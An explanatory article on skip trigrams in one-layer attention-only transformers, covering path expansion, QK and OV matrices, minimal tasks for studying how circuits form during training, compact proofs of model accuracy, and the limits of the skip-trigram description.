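# Skip Trigrams and Attention-Only Models in the Study of How Transformer Circuits Form

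## What are attention-only transformers and skip trigrams?

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current large language models. Given a stretch of text, it assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. An attention-only transformer is a simplified version that keeps attention, which moves information from one place in the text to another, but leaves out the feed-forward layers (also called multilayer perceptrons, or MLPs), which process the information at each place separately. A skip trigram is a pattern of the form "A … B, then C", in which the probability of C changes when A has occurred somewhere earlier and the current word is B. For example, "spoon" becomes more likely after "soup … the", however many words stand between "soup" and "the".

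An attention-only transformer with a single layer learns, roughly, a large collection of skip trigrams. This makes attention-only models useful for studying circuits, which are sets of weights that together carry out one identifiable computation. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), Elhage, Nanda and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic set out the framework that most of this research uses. They wanted to reverse-engineer language models, starting with the simplest ones that still had attention. Their contribution was to use mathematics to read a trained model's weights, and they did not claim much of the mathematics itself as new.

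### From text to a prediction, and from a prediction to training

A transformer works on tokens, which are whole words, word fragments or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Elhage and colleagues used a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. We can write a token as a vector $t$ with one entry for each token in the vocabulary, all zero except for a 1 in that token's place. The embedding matrix $W_E$ turns this vector into a shorter one, typically of 768 numbers in their models.

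That shorter vector, the embedding, is the starting value of the residual stream, a running vector kept separately for each position in the text. Every layer reads from this vector and adds its result back, so the final value is the embedding plus everything the layers have added. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) describes an ordinary transformer block as a sum of three mappings: a plain pass-through, a feed-forward network that acts on each token separately, and attention. An attention-only model leaves out the feed-forward network.

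At the end, the unembedding matrix $W_U$ turns the vector at each position into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each and dividing by the total:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_{c'} e^{z_{c'}}}$$

where $z_c$ is the logit of token $c$. Only differences between logits matter here, since adding the same number to all of them changes nothing.

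The loss measures how bad the predictions are. For a language model, it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over many positions. Gradient descent lowers the loss by repeatedly computing how it would change with each weight and moving all the weights a small step in the direction that reduces it fastest. Gradient flow is the limit of very small steps, in which training follows the differential equation $d\theta/dt = -\nabla L(\theta)$, where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $L$ for the loss.

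Training often includes plateaus, stretches in which the loss hardly falls before it drops. A saddle is a point where the gradient is zero but the loss could still fall in some direction. The function $(1-ab)^2$ has a saddle at $a=b=0$, where changing either number alone leaves the function unchanged but raising both together lowers it. Saddles are one cause of plateaus because gradient descent slows down near them.

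*Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (2025) shows what happens inside a small attention model during plateaus in its training loss. The task used a vocabulary of five tokens, and each token depended on the two before it. At first, both heads in the first layer attended equally to all previous tokens. The loss then fell in stages. The full solution required a head that attended to the token two places back, and one of the heads began to do this only as the model left its last plateau.

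### What one attention head computes

An attention layer has several heads that work in parallel. At each position, a head takes a weighted average of information from that position and earlier ones. The current token, whose vector receives the result, is the destination token, and the tokens that supply the information are source tokens.

Let $x_i$ be the residual stream vector at the destination and $x_j$ the vector at a possible source. The head has four weight matrices of its own. It computes a query $W_Q x_i$ from the destination, and a key $W_K x_j$ and a value $W_V x_j$ from each source. The dot product of query and key is the attention score. A softmax over all the sources available to one destination turns the scores into weights $A_{ij}$, which are positive and sum to one. The head averages the values with these weights, and $W_O$ maps the average back to the size of the residual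 stream. With the scale of the scores absorbed into the weights, the calculation is:

$$\text{score}_{ij} = (W_Q x_i)^T (W_K x_j) = x_i^T \,(W_Q^T W_K)\, x_j$$

$$\text{output}_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij} W_V x_j = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\,(W_O W_V)\, x_j$$

The right-hand sides contain no separate query, key or value weights. $W_Q$ and $W_K$ occur only in the product $W_Q^T W_K$, the QK matrix. $W_V$ and $W_O$ occur only in the product $W_O W_V$, the OV matrix. One can check this by changing the factors. Multiply $W_V$ on the left by any invertible matrix $M$ and $W_O$ on the right by $M^{-1}$, and the head's output stays exactly the same, because the two changes cancel in the product. The same trick works for queries and keys. So there is no point in asking what a particular entry of a value vector means, at least without some further reason to prefer one choice of $M$ over another. (Training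 is another matter, since gradient descent acts on the separate factors.)

Elhage and colleagues write the whole head compactly as

$$h(x) = (A \otimes W_O W_V)\cdot x$$

The symbol $\otimes$ indicates that the two parts act on different sides of the data. $A$ mixes positions, while $W_O W_V$ transforms the vector at each position. Where a head takes information from is therefore separate from what it takes and how it writes the result. The outputs of several heads are added together. Standard descriptions of transformers instead stack the heads' results and multiply the stack by one large output matrix, but this gives the same sum as splitting the matrix into one block per head, multiplying each head's result by its block, and adding the products.

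In a typical model of theirs, with 12 heads, queries and keys have 64 entries each, so the QK and OV matrices are each 768 by 768 but have rank at most 64. These merged matrices are meant for analysis, since running a model with them would be far slower. *Tracr* (2023), which describes a compiler that turns programs into transformer weights, uses the same two matrices for the same reason and points out that the softmax is the only nonlinear step in a head.

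### Expanding the model into paths

The simplest case has no attention layers at all. Such a zero-layer model embeds the current token and immediately unembeds it, so its logits are

$$T = W_U W_E$$

applied to that token. It has no access to anything earlier. The best it can do is to approximate bigram statistics, that is, how often each token follows each other token. It can learn that "Obama" tends to follow "Barack", but it cannot use a name from the previous sentence.

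Now add one attention layer. The residual stream starts as $W_E t_i$, each head $h$ adds its output, and $W_U$ converts the sum into logits:

$$\text{logits}_i = W_U\Big(W_E t_i + \sum_h \sum_{j\le i} A^h_{ij}\, W^h_{OV} W_E t_j\Big)$$

Here $W^h_{OV}$ is the head's OV matrix. Multiplying out the bracket gives

$$\text{logits}_i = \underbrace{W_U W_E\, t_i}_{\text{direct path}} + \sum_h \sum_{j\le i} A^h_{ij}\,\underbrace{(W_U W^h_{OV} W_E)}_{\text{expanded OV matrix}}\, t_j$$

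This step, which Elhage and colleagues call path expansion, turns a product with one factor per layer into a sum with one term per route from an input token to the logits. The direct path has the same form as the zero-layer model. It can still affect only bigram predictions, but it now needs to represent only the part of the bigram statistics that the heads don't account for.

The other terms need the attention weights, and these come from the expanded QK matrix. Substituting the embeddings into the score gives

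$$\text{score}^h_{ij} = t_i^T\,(W_E^T W^h_{QK} W_E)\, t_j$$

Since each $t$ has a single 1 in it, this formula looks up one entry of a table. The expanded QK matrix has a row for every destination token and a column for every source token, and each entry is the score for that pair. The expanded OV matrix is also vocabulary by vocabulary, and each entry is the amount by which full attention to a source token would raise or lower the logit of an output token. If a model gives each token its own dimension, so that $W_E$ and $W_U$ are identity matrices, the expanded matrices are the same as the plain ones.

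A skip trigram, "A … B, then C", combines an entry from each of the two tables. A large QK entry links a destination token B to a source token A, and a large OV entry links A to an output token C. The two tables are also easy to consider separately because everything nonlinear about the model is in the attention weights. If one runs the model once, records those weights and holds them fixed, the logits are a linear function of the tokens.

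### A worked example with four tokens

Take a vocabulary of "soup", "the", "spoon" and "pen", and a model with one head. Its expanded QK matrix has only one entry that is not zero:

| Destination token | Score for "soup" | for "the" | for "spoon" | for "pen" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| soup | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| the | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| spoon | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| pen | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Its expanded OV matrix links "soup" to "spoon", and also contains a little copying, in which a token raises its own probability:

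| Source token | Effect on "soup" | on "the" | on "spoon" | on "pen" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| soup | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| the | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| spoon | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| pen | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Let the text so far be "soup pen the". The destination is the final "the", and its scores for the three positions are 2, 0 and 0. Exponentiating gives 7.39, 1 and 1, which add up to 9.39, so the attention weights are 0.79 for "soup", 0.11 for "pen" and 0.11 for "the" itself. The head then adds 0.79 × 3 = 2.36 to the logit of "spoon" and 0.11 × 1 = 0.11 to the logit of "pen". The direct path contributes whatever the bigram table holds for "the", here some invented numbers that favour "soup" and "pen":

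| Output token | Direct path | Head | Total logit | Probability without the head | Probability with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| soup | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 41% | 16% |
| the | −2.00 | 0.00 | −2.00 | 2% | 1% |
| spoon | 0.00 | 2.36 | 2.36 | 15% | 64% |
| pen | 1.00 | 0.11 | 1.11 | 41% | 18% |

If a second "pen" replaces "soup", the three scores are equal. The head then spreads its attention evenly and adds nothing to "spoon", whose probability is 11%. If the gap grows instead, to "soup pen pen the", the score for "soup" is still 2, because the scores from this QK matrix do not depend on distance. However, the attention weight on "soup" falls from 0.79 to 0.71, because the extra token takes a share. Such interactions are one reason the skip-trigram description is only approximately right.

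In a real model with 50,000 tokens, one expanded OV matrix has about 2.5 billion entries, and Elhage and colleagues searched for the largest ones. They found, for example, "Israel … K, then nes", which makes sense because Israel's parliament is the Knesset and the model's vocabulary splits that word. Most of what they found was copying, in which a head attends to an earlier token that could plausibly come next and raises that token's probability. By a rough summary statistic, 10 of the 12 heads in one model did this to a significant degree.

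Reading the tables takes some care. Adding a constant to a whole row of the QK matrix leaves the attention weights unchanged, so equal scores for different destination tokens may not be comparable. An entry of zero can also mislead, since another head may already produce the effect in question. Still, the correspondence has become a standard starting point. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) treats it as well known that the embedding and unembedding can implement bigrams and that individual heads can implement skip trigrams.

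### Where the name and the idea come from

The name "skip trigram" is adapted from "skip-gram", a term that Elhage and colleagues took from Tomas Mikolov's work on word embeddings. In *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013) trained a simple classifier to predict the words around a given word in order to obtain good word vectors. The predicted words were up to ten places away on either side, with nearer words sampled more often. A skip-gram in this sense is a pair of words that occur near each other. A skip trigram is an ordered set of three tokens in which A comes before B and C comes immediately after B. The older method ignored word order, and *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues, 2013) called this an inherent limitation of word representations.

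The idea of skipping over words is much older than the term "skip trigram". Before neural networks became dominant, most language models counted n-grams, which are sequences of n adjacent words. A trigram model, for instance, estimates the probability of a word from the two words before it. These counts are less useful for sequences that never occurred in the training text. Goodman (2001), in *A Bit of Progress in Language Modeling*, gave the example of a model whose training text contains "Show Stan a good time" but not "Show John a good time". An ordinary five-gram model falls back on shorter contexts such as "a good", after which "time" is not especially likely. A skipping model ignores the name and uses the context "show ___ a good", after which "time" is very likely. Goodman traced such models to papers from 1993 and 1994.

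One of Goodman's models predicts a word from the word directly before it and the word three places back. Today this would be called a skip trigram with a gap of exactly one word. Skipping produced modest gains in Goodman's tests. It helped trigram-sized models a fair amount, but Goodman did not find the results for five-gram models "particularly encouraging". Goodman also concluded that the word directly before the predicted word, which is B in a skip trigram, was by far the most important one to keep. A few years later, in *A Closer Look at Skip-gram Modelling*, Guthrie, Allison and colleagues (2006) allowed one to four skipped words and measured how many of the ordinary n-grams in new documents the resulting patterns covered.

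All these models limit the gap, but trigger models do not. Rosenfeld (1996), in *A maximum entropy approach to adaptive statistical language modelling*, used pairs of words to draw information from further back in a document. *Maximum Entropy Modeling Toolkit* defines a trigger as active if its word occurs anywhere in the preceding text. A trigger reflects the topic, though, regardless of the current word. A transformer's skip trigrams have the same unlimited reach but also depend on the current token.

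A transformer changes how skip trigrams are stored. There are about 125 trillion possible skip trigrams over 50,000 tokens, far too many to count one by one. A head of the usual size in the models of Elhage and colleagues has fewer than 200,000 weights of its own, plus the embedding and unembedding it shares with the other heads. It cannot store a separate number for each skip trigram, so learning useful ones also makes it learn some unwanted ones.

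### What the simplified models leave out

Elhage and colleagues regarded two of their simplifications as superficial. They ignored biases, the constants that a network adds after its matrix multiplications, because ordinary weights can reproduce them with one extra dimension that always equals 1. They also left layer normalisation out of the equations, although their trained models included it. Layer normalisation rescales each residual stream vector before it enters a layer, which makes training more stable. Most of it is a fixed transformation that one can absorb into the neighbouring weights, but it also divides each vector by that vector's own spread. This divisor varies between vectors, so each path through the model has an additional scaling factor that the formulas above omit.

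The formulas also leave out position. The models add information about position only when they compute queries and keys, so it influences where a head attends but never enters the residual stream. A few heads in the one-layer models depended mainly on position, such as one that attended to either the current token or the previous one. A table of scores between tokens captures little of what these heads do.

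The researchers called their omission of MLP layers "a major weakness of our work". They left them out partly because attention posed problems that earlier work on circuits in image-recognition networks had not faced, and isolating it allowed a particularly clean treatment. They had also made much less progress with MLPs. Path expansion multiplies through the rest of the model, but it cannot multiply through an MLP, which applies a nonlinear function to its inputs. MLPs hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, and many attention heads interact with them, so one could understand less than the remaining third of a full model with this method alone.

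More recent work illustrates how attention and MLP layers become entangled. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) uses the same additive logic to unroll a two-layer transformer, including its MLPs, into a graph of paths. The model contains an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it. Attention layers can do this without MLPs, but in the trained model the induction head's queries, keys and values ran mostly through the first MLP.

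## Why study circuit formation on such small tasks?

The expanded QK and OV matrices help show which circuits a trained model contains, but the finished weights may reveal little about how training produced those circuits. In *Position*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue that most research on circuits addresses "what computations does this model perform?" and neglects "why did these computations develop?" Most of these studies examine a single model, often at a single moment in its training.

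Studying only a finished model can give a misleading picture of how it developed. Neurons that respond to only one output class once seemed a promising way to explain models. As Biderman and colleagues recount, other researchers then found that these neurons harm performance and are left over from early training. Skip trigrams may sometimes be temporary too. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues trained a two-layer attention-only model to match images with labels given in the prompt. Early in training, the first-layer heads contributed directly to the predictions, perhaps through skip trigrams. By the end, removing that direct contribution lowered accuracy only from 99.99% to 99.98%, so an analysis of the final weights would have missed the earlier stage.

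### Why formation is hard to follow in a large model

One of the best-studied circuits in a real language model completes sentences such as "When Ann and Tom sat down, Tom passed the salt to". The correct next word is "Ann", the name that occurs only once, and researchers call the task indirect object identification. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced how GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model, does this. They found a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, in seven groups. Roughly, some heads detect that a name has occurred twice, others steer attention away from that name, and a third set copies the remaining one.

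The circuit accounted for 87% of the model's preference for the right name, measured as the difference between the two names' logits. But when the researchers disabled all the main copying heads, the preference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. They also searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently. In the worst case they found, the gap between the two was 87% of the original logit difference, so the circuit was clearly incomplete.

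That analysis covered one fixed set of weights. To explain how the circuit formed, one would have to repeat it at many points in training. Many other circuits would be forming in the same network at the same time, so a drop in the loss might have nothing to do with names. The half-formed pieces would also be hard to recognise, since nobody knew beforehand which 26 heads to expect. And the gradient for one head depends on what the others currently do, so one can't follow that head as though it were training alone.

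### What makes a task minimal

A minimal task avoids these problems by design. Researchers can write down a solution before training starts, ideally as explicit weights, and compare every measurement during training with it. The solution also needs as few cooperating parts as possible, because each extra part adds interactions to the equations that describe training.

The experimenter also controls the statistics of the data. In an artificial task, one can make a pattern twice as common and leave everything else alone, whereas in ordinary text a word's frequency is linked to its meaning, position and neighbours. Singh and colleagues changed properties of their data in this way and found that the loss dropped suddenly at a different time.

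The last requirement is that the inputs be few enough to list. With 64 tokens, there are only 16.8 million sequences of length four, and a computer can check each one. A real vocabulary produces far too many sequences for this. If the list is shorter still, every training step can use all of it. The gradient is then exact, whereas ordinary training estimates it from a random sample. This removes one difference between an experiment and the equations of gradient flow.

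### The smallest case in which two parts must cooperate

A bigram needs one entry in one table. A skip trigram needs two: a QK entry $s$ and an OV entry $v$. In linear attention, where there is no softmax, the head adds $z = sv$ to the logit of C. By the chain rule, the gradients of the loss $L$ are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s} = \frac{dL}{dz}\,v, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial v} = \frac{dL}{dz}\,s$$

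If $v$ is zero, the head attends to the right position but writes nothing, so changing $s$ does not help. If $s$ is zero, the head would write the right output but never receives A. When both are zero, both gradients are zero, and the model is at a saddle point like the one in $(1-ab)^2$. If both start at 0.01 instead, each changes at about a hundredth of the speed it would if the other were already 1.

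Softmax makes the two parts less symmetrical. With $n$ tokens and all scores equal, the head already gives A a weight of $1/n$, so $v$ can start to grow while $s$ is still zero. The head then makes C more likely after A whatever the current token is, much like one of Rosenfeld's triggers. But raising $s$ doesn't help until $v$ has started to grow. *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs* (2026) describes a similar dependence in the tasks it analyses, where training the attention weights alone, or before the output layer, fails to reach the solution.

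### Which tasks researchers use

Several other families of tasks also separate finding a token from using it. In single-location recall, one token among many determines the answer, and its position varies between inputs. *Attention layers provably solve single-location regression* (2024) introduced a version with numerical answers. In *Statistical Advantage of Softmax Attention* (2025), Duranthon, Marion and colleagues proved that softmax attention can reach the lowest possible error on such a task and that linear attention cannot. In *Learning to Recall with Transformers Beyond Orthogonal Embeddings* (2026), Vural, Bietti and colleagues use tokens as answers, so their task closely resembles a set of skip trigrams that all share the same B. A special vector marks the token to find, and the model must learn which answer belongs to that token.

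Associative recall and Markov chains require a further step because the prompt supplies the associations. *How Transformers Get Rich* (2024) gives a construction for the basic recall problem, and *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) reviews the corresponding results for Markov chains.

| Task family | What the model must do | Smallest model |
|---|---|---|
| Skip trigrams | Attend from B to an earlier A and raise C | One layer, one head, for a single pattern |
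| Single-location recall | Find the one relevant token and read the answer from it | One layer, one softmax head (Duranthon and colleagues) |
| Markov chains | Infer from the prompt how often each token follows another | Two layers, one head each, if a token depends only on the one before it (*What One Cannot, Two Can*) |
| Associative recall | Given "cat 3 dog 7 fox 1 dog", answer "7" | Two layers, one head each, no MLPs (*How Transformers Get Rich*) |

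"Smallest" here means having the fewest layers and heads. A single layer can solve the basic recall problem if it is large enough, but *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (2024) proves that it would have to be exponentially larger than a two-layer model that can solve it.

### Two heads in place of twenty-six

In *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, Adhikari (2025) reduced Wang and colleagues' task to its basic logic. The vocabulary has eight tokens: six names, a start marker and a marker that prompts the answer. Each input contains two different names followed by a repeat of one of them, and the model must give the other. There are 30 ordered pairs of names and two choices of which to repeat, so the dataset has 60 sequences. Every training step used all of them. The models had no MLPs and no layer normalisation.

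A model with no attention layer can only guess among the six names. A model with one attention head narrowed the choice to the two names in the prompt and gave each a probability of about one half. One with two heads and the same total number of parameters reached perfect accuracy.

A single head can't solve the task, at least if it treats all names alike. Let its attention weights on the three name positions be $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$, and suppose it copies what it attends to. When the second name is repeated, the right answer receives $a_1$ and the wrong one $a_2 + a_3$. When the first is repeated, the right answer receives $a_2$ and the wrong one $a_1 + a_3$. To be right in both cases, the head would need $a_1 > a_2 + a_3$ and $a_2 > a_1 + a_3$, which is impossible with positive weights. A head that lowers the logits of the names it attends to would penalise the repeated name most, but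 it would then give the four names that don't appear higher logits than the right answer.

In the trained two-head model, the first head attends to the two opening names and supports both. The second mostly supports the right name and opposes the wrong one. If $r$ and $w$ are the directions that raise the right and wrong names, the sum is roughly

$$(r + w) + (r - w) = 2r$$

The match is only approximate, because the second head's output also has a component along $r + w$.

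Adhikari also reports that the second head attends to the repeated mention and to whichever opening name is not repeated. This can be true only as an average over inputs. In a one-layer model, the score of each opening name depends only on that name, its position and the final marker. So for a given pair of names, the ratio between their attention weights must be the same whichever one is repeated. The averages can differ only because individual names have different scores. With a model this small, we can at least check such a description against the equations.

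GPT-2 small uses 26 heads and Adhikari's model uses two, but their tasks are quite different. GPT-2 small has to find names in varied English sentences, whereas in Adhikari's task the names always occupy the same three positions. When Adhikari removed the position information and retrained the model, accuracy fell to about 70%. Adhikari suggests that circuits in large models may be more complicated than necessary because those models learn many tasks at once, which may explain part of the gap. Adhikari analyzed only the finished model, and nobody yet knows when during training the two heads develop their different roles.

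### Guarantees for a model that finds the largest number

With small models, researchers can also prove that an explanation is good enough. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 attention-only models, each with one layer and one head, to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The models started from different random points and averaged 99.92% accuracy.

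All 151 learned much the same circuit. The QK matrix gives larger numbers higher scores, almost regardless of the destination token, and the OV matrix copies the number attended to. Increasing a number by 1 multiplies its attention weight by about 3.4, so 50 gets nearly 500 times as much attention as 45.

The researchers then used this explanation to prove lower bounds on accuracy. One can always run a model on every input, but a good explanation should allow a shorter proof. They compared over a hundred strategies, of which these three show the general trade-off:

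| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Guaranteed accuracy (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Separate the model's paths and check only simpler sequences | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the pattern in the QK matrix | 2 million | 70.2% |

The second proof checks sequences with at most three distinct numbers: the largest, the last and one other. Because softmax takes a weighted average, success on all the relevant simple sequences guarantees success on the mixed ones. The third proof avoids even these checks by using the fact that attention depends almost entirely on the size of the source number. It must then assume the worst possible value for whatever the explanation leaves out, which weakens the guarantee. These worst cases also compound. When Gross and colleagues simplified the embedding, query and key matrices separately, the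 combined error bound became so large that the proof gave no useful guarantee, although the actual error was small.

Later work used the method to compare explanations. Researchers had proposed two different algorithms for the same small networks, which were trained on group operations (a generalisation of arithmetic such as addition on a clock face). *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) turned the older explanations and a new one into proofs, and argued that the older ones did not fully explain the models' behaviour. The main obstacle to using the method on larger models was that someone had to write each proof by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows how to construct a proof, in principle, from a crosscoder, a tool that breaks a network's activity across several layers into simpler features. It obtains informative bounds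 for individual MLP layers, but the errors are still too large for a useful guarantee about a whole language model.

These proofs are useful for studying how circuits form because they establish what training produced, though none of them describes training itself. For the largest-number task, 151 training runs produced the same solution.

Small size alone does not guarantee this kind of understanding. *AlgZoo*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), is a collection of tiny networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters. ARC's researchers believe they more or less understand a 32-parameter network that finds the second-largest of three numbers, but they do not yet understand a 432-parameter network that finds the second-largest of ten. They could build a solution by hand with 99% accuracy, but could not match most of its neurons to those of the trained network. ARC's standard is demanding, since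 an explanation must predict the network's accuracy at least as efficiently as testing it on random inputs. Even so, the example shows that a known solution is only a starting point, because training may find a different one.

### Does the task select the circuit?

Finding a particular circuit is not very surprising when the task was designed around it. The choice of data can also rule out whole classes of circuit. *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale* (2026) objects that many artificial datasets are flat sequences without the nested structure of language. Nothing in such data would lead a model to develop circuits for nested clauses, so researchers can't use it to study how those circuits form.

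But a model can often perform the same task in more than one way. When Adhikari put two heads in successive layers instead of side by side, the model used a different circuit for the same 60 sequences, one that relied on passing information from the first head to the second. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) tracks which of three competing induction circuits prevails in each of 12 training runs of a three-layer model on a single task. Training can also produce more induction heads than the task requires. The model of Singh and colleagues developed several overlapping ones, although any one of its eight second-layer heads could learn the task alone, though more slowly.

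How much the objection matters depends on how many solutions a model can learn. A one-head attention-only model trained on a single skip trigram has essentially one, so its training can't show which of several possible circuits a larger network would learn. It can still show how long the circuit's two parts take to form and which forms first. Only experiments on models trained on ordinary text can show whether the same happens in them.

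## When does the skip-trigram description fail?

Describing a one-layer attention-only model as a collection of skip trigrams overstates what a head can store and understates what softmax attention can compute. A head can't give every skip trigram its own strength. Softmax attention also makes source tokens compete for attention, and a model can use that competition. Researchers noticed the storage limit in 2021, when they first read skip trigrams from trained weights, and began to argue about the competition in 2023.

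### What counts as copying

Copying dominated the one-layer models of Elhage and colleagues, and it sometimes involved more than a token raising its own logit. The tokenizer encoded "Ralph" as one token when a space preceded it, but as two tokens, "R" and "alph", when there was no space. Some heads attended from "R" back to the whole name and raised the logit of "alph".

"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" detects copying automatically using the eigenvalues of each head's expanded OV matrix $M$. An eigenvector is a combination of tokens $v$ that the matrix only rescales, so that $Mv = \lambda v$, where $\lambda$ is the eigenvalue. If $\lambda$ is positive, attending to the combination raises the logits of that same combination. For example, if plural words have positive entries in $v$ and singular words have negative ones, attending to a word from either group raises the logits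 of that group and lowers those of the other. A random matrix has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones, and many complex ones, so mostly positive eigenvalues are unlikely to arise by chance. The paper uses them to classify 10 of 12 heads as copying heads.

A head can have only positive eigenvalues even if some tokens lower their own logits. For example, suppose attending to token X raises the logit of X by 4 and that of Y by 3, while attending to token Y lowers the logit of X by 2 and that of Y by 1. This table has eigenvalues 1 and 2, yet Y lowers its own logit. The eigenvalues always add up to the total effect of tokens on their own logits, here 4 − 1 = 3, so positive eigenvalues show copying only on average. Elhage and colleagues also checked how each token affected its own logit and inspected the weights by hand, and the results agreed. They did not regard any of these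 measures as a full definition of copying. In slightly larger models, they often saw heads that copied a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words, which is copying in some sense but not of particular tokens.

### Why "keep in mind" also produces "keep in bay"

Some of the skip trigrams in the weights were plainly mistakes. If one head raises "mind" after "keep … in" and "bay" after "keep … at", it must also raise "bay" after "keep … in" and "mind" after "keep … at". Elhage and colleagues called these errors bugs and found them often. They compared a head to a function of three variables that must be written as $f_1(a,b)\,f_2(a,c)$, with no term in which all three interact.

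We can make this exact by fixing the source token as "keep" and using linear attention. Head $h$ multiplies a score $s_h(B)$, which depends on the destination token, by an effect $v_h(C)$, which depends on the output token. With the direct path $D$ included, and other source tokens left out, the logits are

$$\text{logit}(B,C) = D(B,C) + \sum_{h=1}^{H} s_h(B)\,v_h(C)$$

Each head's table of products has rank one, so all its rows are multiples of a single row. The sum of $H$ such tables has rank at most $H$. The direct path's table can have a higher rank, but it applies whether or not "keep" has occurred.

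Suppose that "keep" should ideally have these effects:

| Destination token | Effect on "mind" | Effect on "bay" |
|---|---|---|
| in | 1 | 0 |
| at | 0 | 1 |

This is the 2 by 2 identity matrix, which has rank two. If $s$ and $v$ are the lists of the head's two scores and two effects, one head's squared error is

$$\sum_{B,C}\big(I_{BC}-s_B v_C\big)^2 = 2 - 2\,s\cdot v + |s|^2|v|^2 \;\ge\; 1 + \big(1-|s||v|\big)^2$$

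A single head's squared error can't fall below 1. The error is 1 if the head learns "keep in mind" perfectly and ignores "keep at bay", and it is also 1 if the head puts one half in all four cells, so the two solutions are equally good by this measure. Two heads can reach zero error if each learns one phrase.

The direct path can reduce the error a little. If texts with and without "keep" are equally common, the best compromise uses the head for one phrase and puts half of the other phrase's effect in the direct path. The squared error is then ¼ in both kinds of text, because the direct path adds too little when "keep" is present and too much when it is absent.

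Language models train on a loss that depends only on differences between logits, so a head can reduce the loss by raising the right word relative to the wrong one. Linear attention allows negative scores, so one head could do this after both "in" and "at". Attending to "keep" would raise "mind" and lower "bay" when the score is 1, as after "in", and a score of −1 after "at" would reverse the effect. Softmax attention weights are always positive, so whatever one head copies from "keep" ranks "mind" and "bay" in the same order after "in" as after "at".

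An error in one head's table also may not affect the model's predictions. If the direct path already makes "bay" unlikely after "in" and "mind" unlikely after "at", then "keep" can raise the logits of both words and the right one will still be more likely. Elhage and colleagues asked how much these bugs increase the loss but did not measure it.

Copying avoids the problem. When A predicts another A after every suitable B, the ideal table for that source token has only one nonzero column, so its rank is one and a single head can fit it exactly. This may be one reason copying took up so much of the trained models, though words also tend to recur in ordinary text.

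### Letting three tokens interact

One remedy is to change attention itself. In *A Theoretical Study of (Hyper) Self-Attention through the Lens of Interactions*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2025) propose HyperAttention, a layer that scores a destination token together with two source tokens and gives each pair of source tokens its own value vector. They apply it to the phrase "keep the deadline in", where the pair "keep" and "deadline" can raise "mind" without raising "bay" after every "keep … in". Their definition also allows a more direct solution, in which one of the two source positions is the current one, so that the pair "keep" and "in" can have its own effect.

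With this freedom, the number of operations grows as $L^3$ for a text of $L$ tokens. In the linear version, Ustaomeroglu and Qu reduce this to roughly $L R^2$, where $R$ is the size of a head, by reordering the sums. The weights are a harder problem because, with one dimension per token, the array of scores would need a separate entry for every possible skip trigram. A practical version has to compress that array, which makes different patterns share weights again.

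An ordinary transformer can also combine three tokens in its MLP layers, which receive the heads' output together with the current token. *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) studies bilinear MLPs, which multiply two linear functions of their input. Some of the resulting terms combine what a head copied from A with the embedding of B, so their effect on C can depend on all three tokens. In one head, 99 of the 100 largest weights of this kind linked a verb of speaking, such as "shout" or "whisper", with a comma or colon. The rank limit therefore comes partly from leaving out the MLPs.

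### A task that no set of skip trigrams can solve

In 2023, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argued that one-layer attention-only models are not equivalent to sets of skip trigrams. His example is a language with only four strings: ACQT, ADQF, BCQF and BDQT. The model reads the first three letters and must predict the fourth, which is T when the first two are AC or BD, and F when they are AD or BC.

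No single earlier letter helps. After A, the answer is T half the time, and the same is true after B, C or D. Skip trigrams cannot solve the task by adding up their effects either. Let $d$ be the amount that Q itself adds to the logit of T minus the logit of F, let $f_A$ or $f_B$ be the amount from the first letter, and let $g_C$ or $g_D$ be the amount from the second. The two strings that end in T require

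$$d+f_A+g_C>0 \quad\text{and}\quad d+f_B+g_D>0$$

and the two that end in F require

$$d+f_A+g_D<0 \quad\text{and}\quad d+f_B+g_C<0$$

Adding the inequalities in each line gives the same total, $2d+f_A+f_B+g_C+g_D$, which would have to be both positive and negative.

One layer with two softmax heads can solve it. These are the scores when the destination is Q, and what each head writes when it attends to a letter:

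| Source | Head 1 score | Head 1 writes | Head 2 score | Head 2 writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | very low | nothing | very high | nothing |
| B | very high | nothing | very low | nothing |
| C | 0 | T | 0 | F |
| D | 0 | F | 0 | T |
| Q | very low | nothing | very low | nothing |

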